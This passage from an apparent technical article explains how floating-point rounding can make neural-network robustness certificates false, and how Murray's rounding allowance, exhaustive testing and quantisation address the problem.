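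The altered network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The certifier accepted 9,549 of 10,000 images, and the grid search found legal counterexamples for 24 of them. Similar changes produced 204 false certificates for the clothing network and 370 for the CIFAR-10 network, or 7.9% of those issued. Requiring whole grey levels gives no protection here, because both images in every pair are legal. The attacker must control the weights, which is realistic when someone downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a certificate to decide whether to use it.

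### An allowance for rounding

Rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are, so no useful Lipschitz constant describes the program that runs. Murray's corrected certificate keeps the constant of the exact network and adds a separate allowance for rounding. For each rival class, it requires

g − L × ε − E_centre − E_region > 0,

where g is the margin that the running network gives the tested input, L is the Lipschitz constant of that margin in exact arithmetic, and ε is the radius. E_centre bounds the effect of rounding on the margin at the tested input, and E_region does the same for every input within the radius. The proof starts from the observed margin.

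1. The exact margin at the tested input is at least g − E_centre.
2. Moving to another input within the radius lowers the exact margin by at most L × ε.
3. Running the network on that other input can lower the margin by a further E_region.

If g is 0.4, L is 1.3 and ε is 0.3, the ordinary check gives g − Lε = 0.4 − 0.39 = 0.01. Subtracting two allowances of 0.002 each leaves 0.006, so the certificate holds, but subtracting two of 0.006 each gives −0.002, so it fails.

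The allowances come from a calculation that follows the error through the layers. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its Lipschitz constant and adds new rounding error. If every layer doubles the error and adds 0.00001, the error is at most 0.00001 after the first layer, 0.00003 after the second and 0.00007 after the third. The new rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the layer and the number of terms in each sum. The calculation must also rule out overflow, where a result is too large for the format to store.

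The certifier's own arithmetic needs the same care. Power iteration approaches a layer's constant from below, so Murray uses Gram iteration, which approaches it from above. Gram iteration repeatedly multiplies a matrix by its transpose, which squares the constant each time. It then takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries and undoes the earlier squarings with repeated square roots. For the two-by-two identity matrix, the true constant is 1, and the bound falls from 1.414 to 1.189 after one step and 1.091 after two. Murray runs the multiplications in float64 and adds a bound on their rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions for the input layer alone.

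An optional measurement before deployment reduces the allowance. The tester runs the same weights in float64 and measures the difference between the float32 and float64 values. Adding the small bound on float64 error to this difference gives a valid limit on the float32 error for the tested input. The float64 run also provides tighter limits on the size of the numbers in each layer across the region. The next table gives the share of test inputs each method certifies.

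| Network | L2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | With allowance | With allowance and measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS-1024 (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST-ByClass (62 characters) | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
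| EMNIST-Balanced (47 characters) | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

CIFAR-10 loses the most because its inputs leave more to round and its smaller radius makes the allowance large relative to L × ε. Each input has 3,072 values and an L2 length of about 29, compared with about 11 for EMNIST-ByClass. The network's size does not explain the loss, since EMNIST-ByClass uses the same hidden layers and loses little.

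The corrected certifier rejected every false certificate from both searches. This is weak evidence, because a certifier that rejects everything would do the same, and this one did reject everything on the altered networks at the standard radii. The stronger evidence is the proof of the theory, which Murray checked in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs. The certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of Python and has no such proof. The method loses no certificates to the allowance in float64, but it certifies nothing in float16.

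Bounding tools can also allow for rounding error, but they may lose more certified images by doing so. Murray tested this against GPUPoly, which uses linear bounds. In exact arithmetic, GPUPoly certified and correctly classified 41.26% of CIFAR-10 images, and this fell to 3.00% with a partial allowance for float32. Murray's own method fell from 35.95% to 27.52%. The two methods were tested on different regions, with GPUPoly's L-infinity boxes lying inside Murray's L2 balls, and Murray had modified GPUPoly for the test. Murray also lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT and nnenum among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic, so their contest results don't allow for rounding error.

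A Lipschitz grid needs the same correction at each grid point. If E is the total allowance there, the margin condition from Wu and colleagues becomes

D ≤ 2(g − E) / (L_y + L_c).

With a margin of 0.4 and a constant of 5 for each class, an allowance of 0.001 for rounding error reduces the largest diagonal only from 0.08 to 0.0798. But if the allowance is 0.4 or more, no grid is fine enough, because moving the points closer together doesn't reduce the rounding error.

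### Running every case on the deployed program

A check that runs the network on every possible input doesn't need a model of the arithmetic, because each result already includes any rounding error. Jia and Rinard make this argument for their collision-avoidance network, which has 860,672 cases after input quantisation. They say the results are immune to floating-point error if the tester runs the target implementation or an accurate simulation of it.

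Matching the arithmetic in the proof is a strict condition, because a library may choose a different routine for a different batch size, processor or software version. These routines may add numbers in different orders, and the five PyTorch implementations in the 2020 attack show that such choices can change the predicted class. The paper's own timing experiment used PyTorch on a workstation and evaluated the cases in large batches, while an aircraft would probably process one reading at a time.

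Combining exhaustive tests with a rounding bound makes the result less dependent on one machine. If the lowest margin measured on one machine is 0.01, and rounding changes a margin by at most 0.002 on either that machine or a second one, then a case's margins on the two machines differ by at most 0.004. Every case therefore has a margin of at least 0.006 on the second machine, and the tests don't need to be repeated there. Murray's error bound is suitable for this because it holds for any order of adding the products, although the computer-checked proof covers only one order.

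Another solution is to change the network so that rounding errors cannot build up. In 2020, Jia and Rinard suggested making every weight and every value passed between layers a multiple of a fixed step. If the correct results are multiples of 0.01 and the computer's error is always below 0.005, rounding each result to the nearest multiple removes the error. *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking* (2021) verifies the program for a network in fixed-point numbers, with 8 binary digits before the point and 8 after. Its tool found a counterexample for this version of the network in an example with a 5 by 5 pixel image of the letter A. Verification at this level is still limited to small networks. Murray cites a 2025 benchmark of such programs with up to 170,000 parameters, and the tools solved few of its problems.

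A simpler but unreliable method is to prove safety for a slightly larger region than the one claimed, such as proving it at radius 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard reject this because the smaller radius is not guaranteed to add enough margin to cover the rounding error. The margin may barely change near the edge of the region.

### Evidence that a guarantee survives deployment

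Evidence about the inputs has to show where an attacker can make changes and that the checked region covers every value that can reach the network from there. If the attacker uploads files, the check should include resizing and normalisation. If the attacker can write directly to the network's input, checking only whole grey levels is not enough.

For an exhaustive test, the tester should record the hardware, library version, batch size and settings, and show that the deployed program reproduces the test outputs exactly. Any later update requires a new run or a rounding bound that covers both versions. For a proof based on bounds, the documentation should name the number format and operations that the rounding allowance covers, and the deployed program should use only those. Jia and Rinard ask developers of sound verifiers to publish these requirements. Murray's theory does not yet cover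 fused operations, which combine several steps and may round fewer times, or hardware-specific routines.

A failed search for counterexamples is much weaker evidence. Networks with known failures test a tool more rigorously, because a tool that certifies a region containing a confirmed counterexample is certainly wrong. Murray's altered networks can be used for this, and *Testing Neural Network Verifiers* (2024) presents a benchmark with hidden counterexamples.

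Quick tests of individual operations can also reveal a mismatch. Murray ran single additions and multiplications through TensorFlow, another common library, and compared them with correctly rounded results. In float32 and float64, TensorFlow replaced extremely small numbers with zero, which the main proof does not allow for. Murray ran the experiments in a different program and derived larger error terms that also cover TensorFlow's behaviour, but this extension has no computer-checked proof.
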